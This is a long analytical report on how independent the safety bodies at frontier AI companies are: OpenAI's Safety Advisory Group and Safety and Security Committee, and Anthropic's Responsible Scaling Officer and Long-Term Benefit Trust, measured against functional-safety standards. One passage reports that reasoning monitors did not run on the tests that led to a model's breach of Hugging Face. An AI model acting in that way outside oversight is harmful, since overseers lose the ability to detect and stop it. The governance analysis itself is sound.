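OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of company leaders from different functions, can't stop a release. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, it can recommend approving a release, running more tests or adding stronger protections, but company leadership makes the final decision.

The group still has a good deal of influence over what leadership gets to decide. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring into a public benefit corporation, notes that the framework makes the SAG responsible for determining which threats to plan for, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. If the SAG finds that a model has High capability and weak safeguards, leadership can reject its advice, but only knowingly.

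OpenAI's arrangement is closer to IEC 61508 than Anthropic's in one respect, since an IEC assessor also only makes recommendations. But the next IEC assessment would have to cover any advice the company had overruled. By contrast, if OpenAI's leadership overruled the SAG, the public would find out only if the company or someone inside it disclosed this. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, but it would also need to know that the SAG had been overruled.

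An advisory group also depends on the staff who produce its evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a dispute about the team that assessed catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. The *Financial Times* reported that the company had disbanded the team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed. They may disagree about what counts as disbanding. Management controls how the company organises this work, and outsiders had no good way to check which account was right.

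The SAG most resembles I2. Its members come from several functions, so they probably don't all share a direct superior with the people who trained the model. The SAG doesn't reach I3 because the leaders it advises also employ its members and release the models.

| Test | Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic) | Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|
| Management line | Weak: a member of staff with no published reporting line, and in 2024 also the chief science officer | Weak: company leaders advising the management above them |
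| Resources | Oversees resources for the policy, but has no published budget | Relies on teams that management can reorganise |
| Release authority | Fails: shares it with the chief executive | Fails: answers to the leaders who hold it |
| Protection from removal | No published rule | Weak: members are employees of the company they advise |
| Access and competence | Strong | Strong |
| Criteria | Fails: proposes changes to the company's own policy | Fails: oversees the company's own framework |
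| Nearest ISO 26262 level | I1, or I2 with no other post | I2 |

Safety officers and advisory groups both do well on access and competence, which an outside assessor would find hardest to match. But if frontier models belong under consequence D in the IEC table, an assessor would need the independence of a separate organisation. The nearest ISO level to that is I3.

In the table, a body's power also appears to be distinct from its separation from management. Anthropic's RSO can probably block a release but is closely involved in the company's decisions, while OpenAI's SAG has no veto but is less involved in the decision it advises on. Giving the RSO a second vote or the SAG a veto would not make either body more independent.

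### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Much less is public about the equivalent posts at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta. The best comparison comes from Stelling and colleagues, who scored 12 frameworks for SaferAI, a research organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. For each of their 780 marks, they published quotations from the framework, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company or critic can dispute any individual mark.

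One of the 65 criteria was whether the company has a dedicated executive risk officer. The median score was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, mainly because of its Responsible Scaling Officer. Microsoft, Cohere and the Emirati company G42 each scored 25% because their frameworks mention a similar role but don't describe it in detail. The other eight companies, including Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, documented no such officer.

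The scores cover only written commitments, so they don't show that these three companies have nobody in charge of risk. Stelling and colleagues also caution that they marked whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. The companies have published too little to be assigned an ISO level.

In principle, Google, Microsoft and Meta could build a more independent in-house body than OpenAI or Anthropic can. They sell many other products, so a central safety department could answer to someone who isn't responsible for the AI models. But AI is now so important to all three that their chief executives are hardly neutral about when to release a model.

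Companies also fell further short of what is achievable in governance than in any other area. The researchers combined the best mark any company had earned on each criterion into a "peer ceiling". For governance, this ceiling was 75% and the median was 20%, a gap of 55 percentage points. For risk analysis and evaluation, the gap was 22 points, but the ceiling was only 39%. Their explanation is that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while analysing AI risk may need methods that don't exist yet. This makes the poor governance scores harder to excuse, because a company could appoint a risk officer within a few months, whereas nobody knows how to calculate the probability that a new model causes a catastrophe.

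### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop

The people in these posts apply rules that their own companies write. The clearest example is Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026.

In September 2023, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risk at an acceptable level, and to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. According to GovAI, the commitment had an escape clause from the start. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless and clearly bad actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the clause to cover any developer that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

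Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the commitment to pause. The policy now commits Anthropic to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or that dramatically speed up AI progress.

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
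- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Neither condition is likely to apply often, because the first requires a clear lead and the second requires every relevant competitor to be careful. Anthropic accepts that it will often lack the information to know whether either applies and will have to use its best judgement. A small update in April made clear that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances, but it has not promised to.

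Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them in consultation with the Trust, so no outsider has to agree. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Kaplan, who became RSO in 2024, explained a change to the policy by telling *Time* that the company no longer felt it made sense to make commitments alone, given its competition.

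### Pressure on the assessors

Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, gives another reason. Under the old policy, two of the higher thresholds called for safeguards that Anthropic had no realistic way to build in time, including protecting its models from theft by state-backed hackers. The company's leaders thought its models could well cross these thresholds within two years. If Anthropic announced that a model had crossed one, it would have had to pause or slow down alone, which Karnofsky thinks would have been extremely damaging to the company and of little benefit to the public. He says he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic actually made unreasonable judgements.

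This is one person's account, and he had a reason to stress the faults of the old policy because he was defending a change he had argued for. But it was also awkward for someone at Anthropic to admit. His account supports the main argument against self-assessment, since the pressure affected staff who cared about safety and had helped design the rules.

A company can relieve such pressure in two ways. It can reduce the consequences of an unwelcome finding, or it can give the judgement to people who don't bear those consequences. Functional safety standards take the second approach, which is why they require more independence for more severe hazards. Anthropic mostly took the first. Karnofsky argues that a Risk Report can be more honest now because no finding automatically forces the company to stop. That is plausible, but the change removes only the pressure that came from the policy. A report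 that a model is dangerous could still put off customers and draw regulators' attention.

Anthropic took a smaller step in the second direction. It must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust can also request an outside review and must approve the choice of reviewers.

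In an entry for 10 February 2026 in its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) considered whether Claude Opus 4.6, then its newest model, had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. The threshold is for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.

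Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced AI R&D-4 and the threshold above it with a single threshold at about the higher level. Anthropic has since clarified the new threshold twice. In April it specified that AI would have to double the pace of progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not count. In July it specified that a model would not cross the threshold if its contribution only offset a slowdown in other sources of progress. Anthropic's reasons are respectable, because it wants to detect the beginning of rapid self-improvement and admits that this has been hard to define. But both clarifications ruled out a reading under which a model would have crossed the threshold sooner.

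### The case for letting companies revise their rules

Some of Anthropic's rules deserved to change. The first version of its policy required a full round of capability tests every three months. After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late, and that some had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. It concluded that the short interval was causing rushed tests and extended it to six months. An outside inspector might have fined the company for the delay and left the three-month rule in place.

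Karnofsky gives a more important example from May 2025, when Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that one of its models posed little risk of helping novices build chemical or biological weapons. More than nine months later, after much work, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The original policy was written on the assumption that the company could tell when a model crossed a clear line, but in practice there was a wide grey area. Karnofsky doubts that a company that paused alone in that area would persuade anyone else to follow.

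He also argues that rigid rules can distract people from better work. The old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing the theft of its models, and he worries that this drew effort away from ordinary security improvements that would protect against many more threats. He wants people to judge each revision on its merits rather than presume that any change is a betrayal.

GovAI was rather negative about the rewrite at first but became more positive. It concludes that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice, and notes that Anthropic didn't lower any of its existing protections. GovAI still worries that other developers will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting. It suggests some easy additions, such as requiring the board to approve the deployment of any model above a certain capability level.

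Critics in the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* mostly object to how Anthropic had presented the old policy. One writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. He thinks a pause really depended on whether the leadership thought it was a good idea, because if they didn't, they would change the policy. Another says that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky replies that he always expected a new kind of policy to change drastically, and that his hopes for such policies had depended on governments turning them into regulation.

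Both sides accept that a company can't bind itself with a rule that it is free to rewrite. Rules can still change. Committees have revised IEC 61508, and developers of frontier models need faster revision than the makers of industrial controls. But a manufacturer who finds a requirement of IEC 61508 inconvenient has to persuade a committee of people from other companies and countries, whereas at Anthropic the chief executive and the RSO have to persuade the board, after it has consulted the Trust. Karnofsky agrees that "we can't leave this up to the companies".

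### OpenAI's two frameworks

Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. By contrast, according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework for 17 months as of September 2026, although the framework calls for a review at least once a year. The framework still described a corporate structure that OpenAI had since replaced.

A more serious gap was that the framework didn't specify safeguards for models with Critical capability. OpenAI intended to update it before any model reached that level, but Astra got there before the update. OpenAI then chose measures such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and extra monitoring, which the campaign describes as improvised.

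In April 2025, OpenAI would have found it hard to write good safeguards for a hacking ability that no model yet had. The company slowed its training while it worked on safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) presents Astra and the Hugging Face breach as reasons to strengthen safeguards at every stage of training. But OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, before it had finished rewriting the framework. In late September, it was still working on a framework to codify its safety practices for training.

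In these two cases, the company decided when to change its rules and when to leave them alone. In August 2026, OpenAI's framework had no standard for Critical models that its staff could have held the company to.

In May 2026, OpenAI also published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The new framework leaves out the commitment to stop further development of a model that reaches Critical capability. It mostly covers released models, whereas the Preparedness Framework also covers models used only inside the company. It also leaves out the SAG's responsibility for threat models, thresholds and safeguards.

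The law may encourage this. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Every promise in the legal document is a potential liability, so a careful lawyer would advise promising less. Anthropic also has a separate document for complying with the law, according to GovAI. OpenAI could fairly reply that the Preparedness Framework remains in force and that a compliance document need contain only what the law requires. But the SAG's role still rests on a voluntary document, so OpenAI could take away some of the group's responsibilities without breaching the framework that a regulator can enforce.

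### What an internal audit function could add

Large companies in other industries often divide risk management into three lines, a model promoted by the Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body. The first line is the operating staff, who take risks in their daily work and have to control them. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who set rules, monitor the operating staff and challenge their decisions, but still work for management. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the other two and reports to the board.

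At a frontier developer, the researchers and engineers who build and release models are the first line of defense. The SAG fits in the second. The RSO is harder to place, because overseeing the policy is second-line work but approving a release is a management decision. The third line, internal audit, is often missing. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, seven of the 12 companies scored 0% for involving it in their frameworks. Anthropic commits to regular internal reviews of how it implements its policy, but doesn't specify who carries them out.

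Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, propose a way to fill the gap. A chief audit executive would draw up a plan based on the company's main risks, the board would approve it, and the auditors would report their findings to the board. They could examine three levels:

- the model, for example whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what the model can really do
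- the systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and the response to incidents
- governance, including who can approve a release, who can override a safety control and whether bad news reaches the board

Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay releases and go out of date fastest. Audits of governance are cheaper, and their findings stay current longer because companies change their committees less often than their models.

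The cheaper audits could be quite useful. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. An auditor might have found this gap, without knowing much about hacking, by comparing a list of test runs with a list of monitored runs. At Larkfield, an auditor could have warned the board before the release that the chief executive could overrule the safety group without telling the board.

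Internal audit would also do better on the separation tests than the RSO or the SAG. It reports to the board and has no part in releases. The profession's standards call for the board to approve the audit budget and the appointment and removal of the chief audit executive. This is about as close to I3 as a body inside a single-product company is likely to get.

Gomez and colleagues also note that frontier developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could miss several releases. Auditors need access to sensitive technical information, and each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. A fully in-house team is more secure than an outside firm but raises more doubts about independence, so the researchers favour a chief audit executive on staff who brings in outside specialists. They also cite a concern that real independence may be hard to preserve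 in fast-moving companies still led by their founders. Their paper proposes a design and doesn't report results from a developer that has tried it.

Most of what internal auditors do is also closer to a functional safety audit than to an assessment. They could check whether the company followed its framework, whether the SAG saw all the evidence and whether leadership recorded its reasons for overruling the group, but they would still be applying the company's own thresholds. An auditor who reports to the board is only as independent as the board, whose independence depends on who chooses the directors.

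## What power does Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have over safety decisions?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Because the board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, the Trust has more formal power than the Responsible Scaling Officer or an internal auditor. But it doesn't assess models, and it normally hears about a release decision only after management has made it.

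### How the Trust works

Anthropic explained its reasons for creating the Trust in 2023. In an ordinary company, only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, who often receive shares as part of their pay. Directors therefore have good reason to put shareholders first, even when the company's products could harm people who never bought them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors may balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic thought this was not enough, because the law doesn't make those directors answer to the public.

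The Trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which has no claim on profits and no vote on general shareholder matters but allows the Trust to elect and remove a majority of the directors. At first the Trust could elect one director out of five, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article based on the final prospectus for the company's November stock market listing, reports that the Trust has had the right to elect four out of seven since February 2026. One of those four seats requires an additional approval, so the Trust can fill only three on its own.

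The Trust has five seats. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, and since then the trustees have elected new members by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. They must tell the board's nominating and governance committee about appointments in advance. Under the original terms, they also had to consult the directors and the chief executive.

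Trustees earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and receive no shares, as Weinberg and Pau (2026) report in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. They don't gain from a rising share price, which is an advantage over directors and staff who own stock. The pay is large enough that some trustees might not want to lose it, but their fellow trustees, not management, decide whether to reappoint them.

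According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the Trust, trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse for certain reasons, such as to protect confidential customer information or to avoid an expense clearly out of proportion to the benefit.

Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples, the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. Neither example is an ordinary model release.

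### Can the Trust block a decision?

In its registration statement, *Form S-1* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the Class T share generally gives the Trust the authority to elect and remove directors, but no other vote on matters that go to shareholders generally. Anthropic also wrote that the trustees have no authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 22 October 2026, four days before the filing became public, that the Trust could block important company decisions, which is true only in a limited sense. The Swiss magazine Bilanz ran the article in German as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026).

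The Trust can still stop some things:

- Its four directors can outvote the other three on anything that comes to the board.
- Some changes to its own rights need its consent. Under the charter in force in early October, for example, nobody could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock without it.
- Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, it must approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk.

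Only the last of these applies directly to a model, and it has the weakest legal basis, because the board can amend the policy without the Trust's agreement. Directors chosen by the Trust could vote against such an amendment, but that again depends on the Trust's power over the board.

The Trust's power to elect and remove directors would work slowly, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose Anthropic releases a model on 1 March, and a trustee who reads the Risk Report a week later thinks the filters are too weak. She asks the company for the test results, and the trustees request an outside review. The review takes a month, and the reviewers share her doubts. The trustees advise the board to withdraw the model, but the directors side with the chief executive and refuse. The Trust can then replace the directors it elected, and the new directors could withdraw the model and dismiss the chief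 executive. By then customers would have been using the model for at least two months.

Trustees would rarely take such a drastic step, and would probably hesitate over a mostly technical dispute. But the power could matter even if unused, because directors who know the Trust can remove them have a reason to ask management harder questions. Anthropic largely expected the Trust to work this way. It wrote in 2023 that the board would continue to make the important decisions, and that it did not expect the Trust to intervene in daily business or ordinary commercial strategy. It hoped the Trust would give leaders a reason to evaluate models carefully for catastrophic risks rather than prioritize being first to market above everything else.

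### Who can override the Trust?

Anthropic now has five classes of stock, which Lichtenberg sets out in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). They divide the votes in an unusual way:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
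| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The founders' 50.1% of the general vote does not give them control of the board, because that vote elects only three directors and the Trust's four seats are filled separately. Outside investors have even less influence. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of the stock but hold non-voting Class N shares, and the public can't outvote the founders however many Class A shares it buys. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes are split in the same way as the Class A votes.

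The founders also have a large financial interest. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83, although each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake.

Accounts conflict on who can change or abolish the Trust, mainly because Anthropic has rewritten the terms several times. Morley and colleagues wrote in 2023 that changes to the Trust would normally need the trustees' consent, but that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could act without it, and that the required supermajority would grow over time. The most common figure, 85% of the voting power, comes from the charter of the private company. Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*, an automated check of that charter, also found a route based on 75% of the founders' voting shares.

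Neither figure can be relied on for the listed company. By early October 2026, loops could find nothing in the amended charter that let other shareholders override the Trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement. Anthropic then adopted another charter for the listing, and that charter created the founders' Class F share.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the registration statement, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. The employees would presumably do this through Class E, which Anthropic created for votes on limited matters.

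If Mowshowitz is right, the main threat to the Trust is now that the founders, who include the chief executive and the president, could overrule it with their employees' support. Critics used to worry that investors would abolish it to protect their returns. The need for employee support is a safeguard, since many staff presumably care about the company's mission and could refuse. But employees also tend to own stock and trust the leaders they work with, so they may not do much to stop the founders in a dispute with the four part-time trustees.

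The trust agreement is now public. Anthropic filed the trust and founder agreements with the registration statement on 26 October as Exhibits 99.1 and 99.2, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. The *Wall Street Journal* article and loops were correct to describe the trust agreement's terms as undisclosed when they wrote.

The founders' extra votes will end if fewer than three of the seven remain in their holding company for 90 days. When those votes end, the board will also split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report from October 2026. Companies have often used such staggered boards to make hostile takeovers harder. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so its relative power should grow as founders leave.

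### How the Trust has used its power

Directors chosen by the Trust first made up a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The others were Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, the technology executive Jay Kreps, and probably Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Anthropic's announcement of Liddell's appointment didn't name who had chosen him, but loops concludes by elimination that it was the Trust.

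The Trust may have been slow to use its power to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. Longterm Wiki dates the end of the phase-in to November 2024. If that is right, the Trust was entitled to appoint a majority for about 17 months before it did so.

The majority lasted only until May, when Kreps resigned, probably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops. By early October the Trust still hadn't replaced him. That left three Trust directors and three others on the board: chief executive Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president, and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so for at least four months Dario Amodei could have decided any vote that split the board between the Trust's directors and the rest.

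Even with all four of its directors on the board, the Trust loses its majority if one of them votes with the three directors it did not appoint.

The board has created a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Liddell. Management chose neither director, which is a point in Anthropic's favour. Narasimhan also knows an industry that can't sell a product until a regulator has examined the evidence. Neither made his career in AI research, though, so they depend on staff or outside experts to tell them whether a test result is reassuring.

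Turnover among the trustees has been high. The first five were:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the Trust
- Jason Matheny, chief executive of the research organisation RAND
- Kanika Bahl, of the global development charity Evidence Action
- Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend
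- Zach Robinson, then interim chief executive of the charity group Effective Ventures US

Only Shah is still a trustee. As of late October 2026, he served with Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

The most awkward departure is that of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that he had joined the Trust, and later that year he left it to work for the company. Nothing suggests that he acted improperly, and his experience would clearly be useful to Anthropic. But trustees are supposed to be independent of Anthropic, and one who hopes to work there has a reason not to antagonise its leaders. This risk is greater when trustees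 serve one-year terms and people move between the two bodies within months.

The Trust reportedly also played a part in Anthropic's decision in April to give Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations. If it did, it probably acted as an adviser, since its charter powers don't cover releases. A case in which trustees changed management's mind would be better evidence of their influence.

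### The designers' case

Morley, Berger and Simmerman advised Anthropic on the Trust, so they are hardly neutral, but they explain the trade-off clearly. Trustees who answered to nobody could harm the company through bad judgement, but they would be useless if shareholders could easily dismiss them. The designers tried to find a middle way by letting trustees choose their own successors, requiring them to consult the company, and keeping a shareholder supermajority as a last resort. Morley, Berger and Simmerman call the Trust a modest experiment, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it wasn't ready to hold the design up as an example for others.

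Anthropic phased in the Trust's power because it thought that a young company works best with simple governance, and that it would need more checks as its technology began to affect more people. The supermajority needed to change the Trust would grow over time, letting the company fix early mistakes while making the Trust harder to undo later.

Most trusts have beneficiaries who can sue if the trustees neglect their duties, but this one is a purpose trust, which exists to pursue a goal rather than to benefit particular people. According to the designers' account, the trust agreement allows the company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough equity for long enough, to enforce it. The account doesn't list members of the public, whom the Trust is meant to protect, among those who can do so.

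### What critics say, and the replies

Critics argue that the Trust is too weak because a body that others can override will avoid conflicts it might lose. Supporters can reply that overriding the Trust would be public and embarrassing, particularly for a listed company that has told investors the Trust protects its mission.

Some governance scholars regard an override as desirable. A paper by the law professor Fried, which Fortune (2026) covered in June, rates Anthropic's design above OpenAI's and singles out investors' power to end the arrangement as the key difference. Fried is mainly concerned about a controlling body that damages the company and can't be removed. For someone worried about catastrophic risk, the greater danger is that insiders will remove a body that is doing its job, so the same provision can look like a weakness.

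The complaint about secrecy is somewhat weaker now that Anthropic has filed the trust agreement. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, also ends with a commentary from the Trust. But to tell whether the Trust improves decisions or approves everything, outsiders would still need to know what the trustees advised on particular models and whether management listened.

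The best-supported criticism of the Trust is that its members have too little expertise in AI safety. Mowshowitz describes it as "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and its membership supports that description. Christiano was the only member of the first group who led an organisation devoted to technical research on AI alignment, and none of the four current trustees comes from that field. Stubbs comes closest. He is a physicist and a member of JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on national security. Anthropic still listed AI safety first among the trustees' areas of expertise in its registration statement.

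AI creates many kinds of risk, and when Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, Daniela Amodei argued that he would help the company anticipate how AI affects workers and economies. Experience of running large institutions is also arguably more useful than knowledge of neural networks for the Trust's main job, which is choosing directors. Both points are reasonable, but the trustees also have to advise on catastrophic risks, approve some Risk Reports and judge whether outside reviewers are any good. That would be easier with at least one trustee who had tested models for dangerous abilities.

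Experts interviewed for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) also say that Anthropic's filings give it wide latitude in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting humanity. The Cornell professor Sarah Kreps expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. If trustees objected to a profitable release, management could argue in good faith that the release served the mission, because it would pay for safety research or keep a careful company at the frontier. The Trust's purpose mirrors the one in the charter, and neither would settle the argument.

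### The Trust and the separation tests

| Test | How the Trust does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Management line | Strong | Trustees don't work for Anthropic, and management doesn't reappoint them |
| Resources | Mixed | It can request resources, but they come from the company |
| Release authority | Strong | Trustees don't answer to the executives who approve releases |
| Protection from removal | Mixed | The chief executive can't dismiss trustees, but founders and employees together may be able to override them |
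| Access and competence | Access good on paper, competence weak | Broad right to information, but no current trustee comes from technical AI safety research |
| Criteria | Fails | Anthropic writes the policy and thresholds |

The Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group understand the evidence but work for the people they may need to oppose. The Trust has almost the opposite problem. It is well separated from management but poorly equipped to judge a model, so it would not qualify as an independent organisation under IEC's note on in-house assessors. Applying that standard is a little unfair, since Anthropic never meant the trustees to act as assessors, and it matters only when people cite the Trust as evidence that someone independent has checked a model.

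Anthropic's stock market listing has also weakened the separation between the Trust and management in one respect. Because the Trust elects most of the board, Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and doesn't need a fully independent nominating committee. KSL's report notes that Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee, which trustees must notify before appointing a new trustee. The notice gives a senior executive a chance to argue against a candidate before the appointment is final, though it doesn't give her a veto.

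The Trust could make up for its lack of expertise by using its power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. Trustees who don't work for management would then be approving people who can judge the evidence, which would come closer to meeting functional safety standards than either group could alone. The reviewers would still need full access to the model and enough time, and the Trust would have to request the review before the release.

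## Is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee an independent check?

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can block the release of a particular model, which Anthropic's Trust generally can't do. Two of the SSC's members are AI researchers. But it learns about models mainly from the managers it oversees, it has no known staff of its own, and most of its members are OpenAI directors.

### From advisory committee to board oversight

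OpenAI's board created the committee on 28 May 2024, when the company had just begun training a new frontier model. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to it: Bret Taylor, who chaired it, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Five senior employees joined them: the chief scientist and the heads of security, preparedness, safety systems and alignment science, so six of the nine members worked for the company. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June when he became a director.

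The first version of the committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to review OpenAI's safety processes within 90 days, so the heads of the safety teams on the committee were partly reviewing their own work. These reviewers would not have met the lowest level of independence in IEC 61508.

After the review, the board turned the SSC into what it called an independent oversight committee. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) listed four members: D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman and a new chair, Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The announcement didn't mention that Altman had left, but Morris (2024) reported it the next day in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board*. The five employees were no longer on the list either. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official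 steps down abruptly*, only the chief scientist and the head of security, of the five, stayed in the same or similar jobs at OpenAI.

The new committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Company leadership would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, and it would receive reports on how models behaved afterwards. It had already reviewed the safety criteria and test results for o1, which OpenAI released that month. OpenAI also promised a new safety framework, with clear criteria for launching a model, that the committee would have to approve.

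### What the attorneys general secured

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and by 2024 it wanted to restructure its commercial business to raise money more easily. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of that business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, supervise charities in their states. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means "all of humanity". Both attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025, on conditions set out in a signed agreement (California Attorney General, 2025) and in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025).

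OpenAI now has two boards, one for the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and one for OpenAI Group PBC, the public benefit corporation that builds and sells the models. The Foundation received about 26% of the company, worth $130 billion at the time, according to KPBS (2025). It controls the company through a separate class of stock that lets it appoint and remove directors, much as the Class T share does for Anthropic's Trust.

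The conditions that matter most for the SSC are these:

- **Place in the structure.** The committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can't move to the company's.
- **Approval right.** The company and the nonprofit must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security.
- **Power to halt.** The committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where the company's risk thresholds would allow the release.
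- **Duty to the mission.** On safety and security issues, the company's directors and the committee's members must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
- **The chair.** The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit board only. He can attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that its directors get on safety.
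- **A second separate director.** Within a year, at least one other nonprofit director must also have no seat on the company's board.

Kolter told the Associated Press that the agreements largely confirm powers the committee already had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*). But OpenAI must now notify California's attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute. The California agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. Anthropic's board, by contrast, can amend the policy that gives the Trust its say over some Risk Reports.

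Because it can halt releases, the committee is also not bound by the company's own thresholds. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) apply their companies' frameworks, but the SSC could decide that a model below every threshold was still too dangerous to release.

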